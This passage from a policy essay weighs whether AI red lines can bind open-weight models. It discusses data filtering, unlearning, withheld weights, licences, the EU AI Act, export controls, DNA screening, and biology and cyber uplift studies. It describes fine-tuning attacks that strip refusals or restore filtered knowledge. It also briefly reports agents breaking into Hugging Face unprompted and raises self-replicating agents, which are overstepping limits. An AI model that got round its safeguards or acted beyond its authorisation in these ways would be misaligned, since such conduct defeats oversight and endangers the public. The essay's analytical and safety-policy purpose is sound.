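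Developers could also train a model on falsehoods about a dangerous subject, so that it would give wrong answers even after its safeguards were removed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by having an AI model rewrite hazardous biology texts with errors and mixing the results into the training data. This was not convincingly better than leaving the subject out, and further training on the altered texts often raised the models' scores on the real biology questions. The researchers suspect that even false texts pointed the models to the right concepts, and that the errors, introduced piecemeal, did not form a coherent false account.

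*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) pursues a more demanding goal than earlier work. It is about preventing a released model from later acquiring a chosen ability, even from clean data the developer has never seen, while keeping the model useful for everything else. A method that achieved this would refute premise 3 for that ability, but it would have to withstand the kind of independent testing that earlier defenses failed.

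### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can avoid having to delete dangerous knowledge from a model by keeping the dangerous material out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* is the fullest public test of this idea. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but some were trained on a filtered version.

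The filter first checked each training document against a list of technical terms that an AI model had drawn from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which were more than 90% of the total. It then ran the rest through a small classifier, which the researchers had trained on expert-labeled examples to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology, and dropped those that scored above a threshold. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped everything the word list caught, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model. The filter also removed many harmless documents, because the researchers preferred losing those to letting dangerous ones through.

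They tested the models on two versions of the biology questions from WMDP, both designed to prevent a model from scoring well without knowing the subject. One version kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the choices alone. The other had 1,076 questions and never showed the model the choices side by side. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On subjects outside biology, they scored about as well as the unfiltered model.

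The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the hazardous subjects. The table compares the results with those for circuit breaking on an unfiltered model.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | At chance when the choices are hidden; somewhat above it when they are visible | Comparable overall, and slightly better when the choices are visible |
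| Further training on unrelated text | No change | Protection soon lost |
| Further training on hazardous text | Scores rise but stay well below the unfiltered model's | Protection lost more than ten times sooner |
| Answer supplied in the question | Model uses it | Model largely fails to use it |
| Answer supplied, after further training on hazardous text | Model uses it | Model uses it |

The third row shows the best result that any safeguard inside the weights has achieved in a public test of this kind, and this result made the paper influential. How reassuring it is depends on the attacker's budget. The 300 million tokens are less than a thousandth of the models' original training data, and the attack took about 17 hours on two specialized chips. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later pointed out that attacks lasting thousands of steps may cost only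 tens of dollars. They think the attacker's main difficulty might be finding enough suitable text, but nobody has established how hard that is.

The last two rows show more serious failures. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could read the summaries, even though they had never learned the subject. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the summaries, but no defense or combination of defenses in the study held up when the researchers combined the summaries with further training.

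In a 2025 footnote, the researchers played down this weakness. They reasoned that someone who can find the right document and give it to the model could simply read it, so the model adds little. O'Brien (2026) withdrew the point in a LessWrong post. He wrote that he had based his judgment on the chatbots of summer 2025, but by autumn 2026 AI agents were helping him enormously with programming, which he already knew how to do. Having the information is only part of a difficult project, and a capable agent can do much of the rest. He now considers filtering insufficient for open-weight models and worries that *Deep Ignorance* presented it too optimistically.

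O'Brien's change of mind rests on an analogy, and the experiment doesn't settle the question. Each summary contained the answer to its question, so a model needed only to find it. A weapons project would require someone to choose among many documents, notice what they leave out and work out why a procedure failed. Human experts search their own subject better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. If ignorance handicaps a model on long tasks, filtering offers more protection than the table suggests, but that advantage could shrink as models get better at learning from what they read.

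### Larger models and other subjects

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and deliberately weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered version got half the public biology questions right, and used the rest of their computing budget for the filtering experiments. A larger model learns more from each document, so it might also learn more from the few hazardous texts that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

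Companies with much larger models have also reported filtering their data, with mixed results. O'Brien has noted that Anthropic's findings were similar to those of *Deep Ignorance*, while OpenAI found a filter ineffective for its open-weight gpt-oss. The companies rarely reveal how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell whether model size, subject or filter quality explains the difference.

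The largest published comparison comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, and concerns hacking. In October 2026 the company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-weight class, more than 400 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. According to Moonshot's account, summarized in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's exercises, and removed both while keeping the ordinary programming work. On an internal test, the model had to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with up to three attempts at each. A version trained with the security material and tasks left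 in solved 90.5% of the test, and the released version solved 81.0%.

The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still succeeds about four times out of five and so remains capable of attacks. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability." It had not promised to prevent this lower level of capability.

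The result is also a poor test of the method in *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot applied its filtering late. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so it started with whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security. Maier's summary mentions no attempt to restore the missing skill through more training.

Hacking may also be hard to filter out because finding a flaw to fix it requires nearly the same skill as finding it to exploit it, and both depend on understanding how programs work. A developer can drop a large part of virology from the training data and still sell a good general assistant, but would lose many customers by dropping programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as promising for open-weight models, and as more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrower behaviors.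 Casper and colleagues list cybersecurity among the open questions because its harmful and beneficial uses are so intertwined.

Even in biology, excluding hazardous data from training doesn't always prevent a model from acquiring the related capabilities. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences instead of text, whose developers had filtered hazardous data out of its training set. Further training restored some of the missing capabilities. Even before this training, Evo 2's internal calculations contained enough information to make some predictions about viruses as accurately as a model trained without the filter. The model had apparently learned the relevant patterns from harmless sequences.

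Readers of O'Brien's posts raised the same objection to filtering in language models. One argued that a model that reasons well and knows ordinary chemistry might work out how to build a bomb without having read about bombs, and that the only sure way to prevent this would be to make it worse at chemistry or reasoning. The commenter conceded that the models of 2025 were poor at such reconstruction. Today's models are far better at original work, so the good results of filtering in small, weak models may not carry over to them.

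### A limit on capability in place of a limit on behavior

Where filtering works, the model falls under the exception to premise 1, because it lacks the dangerous ability. Stripping the refusals from such a model therefore gains a modifier very little. In a University of Oxford announcement, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." The missing basis explains why filtering lasted longer than competing safeguards, but the claim about further training is stronger than the table supports, since the scores did rise with further training.

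Nobody enforces the behavioral red line on copies of such a model, but enforcement is unnecessary as long as the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Filtering is therefore not a counterexample to premise 3, which is about safeguards that restrain an ability the model has. A government that relied on filtering to keep open models from helping with weapons would have replaced its behavioral red line with a limit on capability, even if the law still called it a behavioral red line.

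A limit on capability applies to everyone, so the filtered model is as unhelpful to a vaccine laboratory as to a terrorist. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could reduce this problem by training the model without the hazardous material and then letting vetted customers use it with a library of that material. The model's ability to use documents it has never seen would then be an advantage. The publisher of an open-weight model can't restrict this use to vetted customers, because anybody can supply the documents.

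The developer also can't promise that filtering will keep a model within a line on capability, because a model given the right documents can do more than it has learned. To close that gap, the developer would have to stop the model from using what it reads, as circuit breaking does. But the model would still have the ability, and someone with the weights can remove the safeguard. Premise 3 therefore applies again to the danger that filtering doesn't reach.

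### Keeping part of the model back

The remaining proposals all withhold something from the download.

A developer could publish most of a model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and keep a few on its own server. The user's computer would do most of the calculation but would need the server for every word, so the developer could refuse dangerous requests or cut off a user. Researchers have developed such split models mainly for other purposes, to run large models on small devices or to hide users' data from the developer. The main doubt is whether the missing part can be kept from attackers. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers can easily reconstruct it when it is small, and nobody knows how the difficulty grows with the model's size or the share withheld. Constant exchange with the server also makes the model slower, and so less attractive, than an ordinary open-weight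 model.

The developer could also withhold knowledge instead of layers. It would train the model to store what it learns about a hazardous subject in a separate group of weights, called a module, then leave the module out of the public version and supply it only to vetted laboratories. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites early work on modular training and the localization of knowledge. If the separation were clean, one training run could produce a full version for vaccine researchers and a public version without the hazardous knowledge. The public version would still face the same tests as a filtered model, including hostile training and supplied documents.

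Encryption would let the developer publish all the weights in a form that others can't read. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer would distribute the encrypted model but keep the sole ability to encrypt users' requests, so every request would still pass through the developer's service. The method is mathematically sound but extremely slow. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are roughly a hundred times larger, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is tens of thousands of times larger.

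Hardware locks would let a model run only on approved chips, which would check that they are allowed to run it. This resembles the controls that Gomes prefers to restrictions on weights. Conventional software already uses chips with such security features. But everyone who wanted to run a locked open-weight model would need to own the right equipment, and Casper and colleagues expect the method to be useful in niche applications at best.

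Split models, encryption and hardware locks could in principle let a behavioral red line bind a model that runs on someone else's computer, because the developer or the chip maker would keep control. Casper and colleagues don't count such models as open-weight releases, since users can't run the full model independently. They recommend these methods as intermediate stages in which a developer can watch for problems before deciding whether to publish the weights. By contrast, anyone could run a model without its hazardous module without asking permission, and any protection would come from what the model had never learned.

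## Whether licences, hosts and laws on users can take the developer's place

If safeguards inside the weights can't keep a model within a red line, someone other than the developer has to. Premise 4 is that nobody else is both obliged and able to do this wherever copies run. The candidates are the people who modify and use the model, the companies that host it or rent out machines to run it, and the suppliers of whatever else a wrongdoer needs. The test for each is whether they have a duty, they can fulfill it, and others can discover a breach, as is true of drivers under a speed limit.

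### Licences that forbid harmful use

A licence is the owner's permission to copy and use something, usually on conditions. A developer's licence can forbid the use of its model for weapons or malware, and if someone breaks the terms, the developer can ask a court for damages or an order to stop. Companies have good reason to comply, since they have lawyers to read the terms and assets they could lose in a lawsuit.

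Most leading open-weight models have licences that don't forbid particular uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models use permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not approve licences that exclude a field of activity, so Apache 2.0 and MIT can't forbid weapons work. Another 17.8% have custom licences that list forbidden uses, as Meta's Llama models do. Some developers attach a separate list of forbidden uses to a permissive licence, but the licence often overrides the list.

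When a developer does set terms, they tend to become less visible as other people adapt the model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how quickly this happens. In October 2025 they collected the records of 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face and used tags, descriptions and names to work out which models were derived from others. They found 1,033,781 links between a parent model and a derivative, such as a fine-tuned version, a compressed copy or a merger of several models. They then used a program to search the licences for prohibitions tied to particular harms, such as surveillance or malware, and checked its results against 200 licences labeled by a person and an AI model. In this sample, the program found 91% of the licences with ethical-use terms, and 96% of those it flagged had them.

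The researchers started from 1,916 original models with such terms and followed 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps of derivation. The share *S* that still showed the terms after *h* steps fell roughly along this curve:

*S*(*h*) ≈ 2^(−*h*/1.31)

The share therefore halves about every 1.31 steps, so on this curve only about a fifth of the models three steps down still show the terms. The decline was broadly similar among the descendants of Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

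Xu and colleagues also examined whether an outsider could tell from public records which restrictions apply to a model. This was possible for 38% of the models one step down, for more than half at some of the next three steps, and for only 9% at seven steps. The usual obstacle was that the model or one of its ancestors had no clear licence.

Xu and colleagues point out that a missing label does not cancel a legal duty. Someone who downloads a seventh-generation model may be bound by terms they have never seen, although a court might hesitate to punish them. The study also covers only one website at one moment, and it counts labels without measuring whether anyone complies with the terms. There is very little evidence on compliance. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), which analyzed the licences of 1.7 million models, argues that researchers still lack the tools to track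 it.

Part of the problem is fixable. For comparison, Xu and colleagues studied PyPI, a public library of Python software in which each package lists the other packages it relies on in a machine-readable form. They scored how restrictive each package's licence was, starting from packages with the strictest kind of open-source licence. The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. Model weights contain no such list, so a model's licence terms survive only if each new publisher repeats them.

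A hosting site could require publishers to repeat the licence terms of the models they build on. In the researchers' simulations, a rule that unlabeled models inherit their ancestors' terms had no effect when the site enforced it on fewer than half of them, because many had no labeled ancestor. A stricter rule, which gave every unlabeled model definite terms that were restrictive by default, worked better. The researchers defined a "governance horizon" as the depth at which fewer than 20% of models have a clear status. Enforcing the stricter rule on half of the unlabeled models moved the horizon from 7 steps to an average of 8.5. Enforcing it on three quarters moved the horizon to about 20, though results ranged from 8 to more than 30.

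Better labels would help a business that wants to comply. But someone who plans to build a weapon is already prepared to commit a far more serious offence than breach of contract, and the developer could sue only after finding out about the plan. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) treats responsible-use licences as statements of expectations that can't govern later harm without wider oversight.

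### When a modifier becomes responsible

A government can place the duty on modifiers by law rather than by contract. The EU's AI Act regulates the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Publishing a model for download counts as putting it on the market. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their providers must test them against deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. An open-source licence doesn't exempt providers from these duties. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out specific measures, or by showing that other measures are adequate. The European Commission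 has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A common estimate of training effort shows how high that threshold is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. Fine-tuning leaves *N* unchanged, so a modifier crosses the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used, which is more than 5 trillion for a model trained on 15 trillion. A person who removes that model's refusals with 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses 5 million tokens, a millionth of the threshold. The largest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 300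 million tokens.

A modifier often won't know how much computing power was used to train the original model. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the threshold is then a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The firm expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present, although the Commission thinks more will in future.

The duties of modifiers who do qualify depend on the original model. For an ordinary model, the modifier need only document the changes and the new training data. If the original has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified version does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties as well, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's summary. Such a company can use the Code of Practice to comply, as the original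 developer can.

This system works for businesses. A company that can pay for a third of a large training run can be identified and probably has European customers, and it can keep the model's refusals or add its own filters. Someone who strips a model's refusals over a weekend and reposts it under a pseudonym has none of a provider's duties, because the Commission assigns those duties by how much computing went into the change, regardless of how dangerous the result is.

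The Commission could change that by treating anyone who deliberately removes safeguards as a provider, since its guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The reposter would then have a duty, which they could easily meet by not posting the model. But the Commission would still have to identify an anonymous account, possibly outside Europe, and copies of the model would stay in circulation even after it did so.

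### Hosting sites and services that run models

A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a model, require an account before a download, or make publishers declare their terms. It can see what people publish and how often others download it, but not what they do with the model afterward. Fast copying also limits the host's control. An article in Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that people share published weights around the world "in minutes" and that an American ban would stop only legitimate users. The article itself favors banning models that fail a safety review and treats enforcement as a problem for governments to solve.

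Hosts in the United States may acquire new duties, but these may not match the red lines. According to a September 2026 article in Lawfare, proposals debated in Washington included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Liability based on country of origin would cover a harmless Chinese translation model but not an American model without refusals. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

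Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers have the same means of control as the developer of a closed model, so a government could require them to use the safeguards that closed-model developers already use. But anyone who dislikes those safeguards can rent a server and load the model themselves.

A cloud company that rents out bare machines knows who pays, which chips they use and for how long. It usually doesn't know which model is running or what the model writes, and business customers pay for that privacy. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models with the potential for malicious cyber use. The rule never took effect, and it would not have covered the use of a finished model.

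NIST (2026), the US standards institute, used three workshops and a literature review to identify the difficulties of monitoring AI after release. One recurring problem is that developers, hosts and service providers each hold only part of the information. A developer learns how people use its model only if the businesses that run it monitor that use and report what they find. Those businesses may be unable to share this information, because activity logs can contain personal data that the law forbids them to share without consent. Researchers have proposed watermarks, hidden patterns in a model's output that would reveal its origin, but a hostile user can easily remove them from text. One work that NIST reviewed also criticizes the lack of a central body to collect incident reports.

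These gaps also weaken the EU rule that requires publishers to report serious incidents, because the publisher of an open-weight model can report only the incidents it hears about from others.

### Models that need a server

Whether a host is involved depends largely on the model's size. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with the necessary computing power can use published weights however they like, including for cyberattacks. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models require specialized hardware, while others fit on a personal device.

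The main constraint is memory, because a computer has to hold the weights while it calculates. The figures in the table assume that users compress the weights to about half a byte each, which causes some loss of quality. A running model also needs some memory for the text it is processing.

| Weights | Memory at half a byte each | Typical equipment | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop | Nobody |
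| 70 billion | 35 GB | An expensive personal computer | Nobody |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with several specialized chips | Usually a cloud company |
| 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | A server with eight or more specialized chips | Usually a cloud company |

For the largest models, then, most people need a supplier, who could refuse to serve them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found that removing safeguards adds the most danger in large models, so the hardware barrier is highest for the models where it matters most. But people with enough money or patience can get around it. A rich criminal group or a government can buy its own servers, and a patient user can run a model too large for their computer's memory from disk, at a tiny fraction of normal speed. That speed would be useless for an agent attacking a network in real time, but perhaps tolerable for someone with a few questions about virology.

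The barrier also weakens over time as developers fit more ability into smaller models. Renting a machine leaves a billing record that police can consult later, but it rarely stops misuse in progress, because cloud companies mostly don't inspect what runs on the machines they rent out.

### Export controls on something already published

Governments have long used export controls to keep dangerous technology from rivals. Under these controls, a company needs a licence before it sends listed goods or information abroad. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights. He argues that export controls can still help, "but only at the right chokepoints."

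Export controls are an unpromising way to restrict published weights. The first US export controls on model weights, written in January 2025, covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, as the law firm Perkins Coie notes, did not control open-weight models. The next administration abandoned the rule within months. An article in Just Security explains that to obey an export control, a publisher would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads the model, which would then no longer be openly available. The control would also do little about domestic misuse.

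A dispute over two closed models shows what such controls need to work. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The legal basis was new. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the department had previously held that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) considers the restriction hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere.

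The order took effect because Anthropic could withdraw the models from every customer. If it had published the weights, the order would have stopped only further downloads from its own site.

After a model is published, governments can still control what nobody can copy, above all chips and time on rented machines, though even these controls have gaps. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that China depends on foreign cloud computing because its own chips are weaker, and that it uses the cloud to get around American chip controls. A government could close part of that gap by requiring cloud companies to check their customers. The same checks would give it some control over anyone who rents a server to run a very large open-weight model, but would have no effect on a model that fits on a laptop.

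Governments can also press developers over their next models. In July, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it almost certain that the United States would put some Chinese technology companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may supply to them. Uren added that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. At most, such measures would discourage future releases. States also lack a common rule, since the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) finds it open to interpretation whether existing multilateral export control standards cover AI models at all.

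### Criminal law and checks on physical materials

Criminal law applies to users regardless of the model they use. Building a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network is a crime in most countries, whether the offender used an open-weight model, a closed one or a textbook. The law places the duty on the user, who is able to obey it. The conversation with the model may leave no trace outside the user's computer, but the crime often leaves evidence, such as purchases, network records or victims. However, police may discover the crime only after the damage is done, and some offenders live where no court can reach them.

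For biological weapons, a check is possible before any damage is done, because laboratories commonly order custom DNA from specialized companies. These companies build the molecules from a sequence that the customer sends as text. They can compare the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, check who the customer is and refuse the order. They are registered businesses with records, so others can find out whether they made these checks. DNA suppliers pass two parts of the test more easily than anyone who handles the model.

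DNA suppliers in the United States mostly have no legal duty to screen orders. The Scientist criticizes this reliance on voluntary participation. A Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. The text published by the U.S. Congress gives the government a year to write the rules. California's Assembly Bill 1864 has similar aims within that state. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed the federal bill and noted that many leading American firms already meet its standards. A legal duty would therefore matter most for the remaining suppliers, which a person with a suspicious order would seek out. Other countries would also need similar laws, since DNA can be shipped across borders as easily as other small parcels.

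Screening also has a technical weakness. It works best when an order resembles a known threat. According to The Scientist's article, AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks different but keeps its dangerous function, or help someone split a design into parts that each look harmless. A capable open-weight model without refusals could therefore help a wrongdoer get past the check meant to make up for their absence. The senators behind the bill call screening a stopgap while the government works out a broader strategy.

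### Harms for which rules on human use may be enough

Premise 4 is false for copies that a company runs as a service, because the company could keep the model within the red line if the law required it. It is partly false for models so large that most users must rent a server to run them. It is true for a model on someone's own computer, where only the user controls the model's behavior. A government also cannot confine a published model to places where someone other than the user monitors it.

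Licences, criminal law and supplier checks can still deter people, slow them down and help police catch them. These measures enforce a limit on what people do. The rule that an AI system must not help build a weapon becomes a rule that people must not build one, with or without AI, and most countries already had that rule.

Rules on use may be enough for several of the uses on the Global Call's list. Social scoring and mass surveillance require large institutions, which courts can identify and order to stop. A city that scores its residents with an open-weight model is about as easy to sue as one that uses a closed model. Rules on use may also be adequate for crimes such as ordinary fraud, where each offence does limited damage and victims tend to report it. Societies already live with some fraud and try to keep it rare. The danger is that cheap models could produce more cases than the police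 can investigate.

Punishment offers much less protection against a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because even one successful attack is too many and the person responsible may not care about prison. Most of the protection has to come from the physical stage, where suppliers can refuse orders, so it depends on how complete and how good their screening is. Large cyberattacks have no such stage. The attacker may be in another country, and the damage may be done within hours.

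Rules on human use are least suited to self-replication, because they assume that a person wanted the result. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 although nobody had told them to. If an open-weight agent copied itself onto other machines without being told to, a court might convict whoever started it of recklessness, but the copies would keep running until the owners of those machines noticed them.

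## Three red lines tested on open models: weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication

Rules on human use cover the gravest harms poorly, so it matters what a developer can still promise when it publishes a model. It can't promise how other people's copies will behave, but it can truthfully report what the weights could do when its own staff attacked them with a stated budget. Whether such a report would satisfy a red line depends on the line's wording, which differs a good deal between weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication.

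### Weapons: a line with a comparison built in

The Beijing line forbids AI systems to "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction. This describes something a system does, but a single answer can't show whether the system has done it. A tester has to compare what people achieve with the model and what similar people achieve without it. Researchers call the difference uplift and often express it as a ratio:

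uplift = success rate with the model / success rate without it

A developer can estimate uplift before publication by testing a version of the model that no longer refuses. The estimate applies to every copy as long as nobody puts much more effort into modifying the weights than the developer did. The weapons red line can therefore work as a limit on worst-case capability with little rewording, and it remains more effective after publication than the other two.

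This red line needs clearer definitions. "Actors" could mean novices or trained virologists, and "substantially" has no numerical threshold. The baseline matters even more, because "without the model" could mean with only a search engine or with every model already online. If the baseline includes existing open models, each new developer can truthfully say that its release adds little. Suppose each of ten releases raised a novice's chance of success by 20% over the one before. None of these increases would look substantial on its own, but together they would raise the chance about sixfold.

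Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time who could not train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained gpt-oss to comply with dangerous requests until it refused almost none. For biology, they rewarded it for solving problems with a web browser, including some based on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security contests, in which players break into deliberately flawed programs.

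The researchers compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

One biology test asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the attacked version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The attacked version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It also scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led that one by only a point. On outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

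Extra training raised scores on the hardest hacking contest puzzles by less than the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the attacked model had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. A developer can truthfully promise that an open model stays below such a level, because the promise already allows for the loss of the model's refusals.

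The evidence behind it was limited because most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, the training sets were small, and a real attacker might have built better tools around the model. Wallace and colleagues also left the rival open models unmodified, which understated what people could already do with them and overstated how much the release added. However, they warned that developers should also consider the absolute level of danger, since a series of small increases could add up to a high one. They thought even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace.

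The study is now a historical baseline. In June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 95.5% for GPT-5.5.

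In a narrower test of biological danger, CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. The model answered more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The graders scored compliance and detail, not accuracy, and CAISI did not test a version without refusals. The result shows how readily the published model answers questions about dangerous biology, but not how much a person could achieve with the answers, so it can't support a promise like OpenAI's.

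### What novices achieved in the laboratory

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people and withhold it from others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading closed models of the time, with the safety filters off. Their tasks imitated the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

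Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but chance could explain the difference. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI multiplied people's success by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means that people did worse with AI.

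So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that AI helped partially. The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

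The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. Participants used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 only in the last weeks. If CAISI is right about GLM-5.2, people can now download a model as capable as a closed one released months after the trial ended. Some of the participants' obstacles were also faults in the models, which often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials. Better models can remove those obstacles. They may help less with a beginner's lack of manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

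AI models helped novices more in a study where all the work was done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and the plausible range, from 2.63 to 6.87, lies entirely above the laboratory trial's. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison, though that comparison is uneven because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

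The models alone often did better than the novices using them. This suggests that a novice's own skill will be less of a limit once an agent can do the work without supervision. A separate study by the UK AI Security Institute, described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus.

Given these results, the wording of the Beijing line matters. It covers the ability to "design" weapons, which is mostly work on paper and screens, where the evidence of uplift is strong. A line about the ability to build a weapon would rest on the laboratory evidence, which is much weaker, so the same model could fail a test of design and pass a test of building.

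### Cyberattacks: what counts as autonomous

The red line on cyberattacks forbids systems "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious losses, whether or not criminals already have tools that can do the same. A developer therefore can't defend a release by pointing to an equally capable model that is already online. But the word "autonomously" may exempt many systems that need human help to carry out an attack.

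Suppose a criminal tells a model to break into a company, and the model locks the company's files without further help. On a strict reading, the attack was not autonomous, because a person ordered it and chose the victim. A red line against autonomous attacks would then cover only those that nobody ordered, like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026. On a looser reading, the attack was autonomous because the model carried out every step. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk assessment by Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses the looser sense. It defines an attack as autonomous when the AI is the main operator from the first survey of the target to the final goal, even if it is working for a malicious user.

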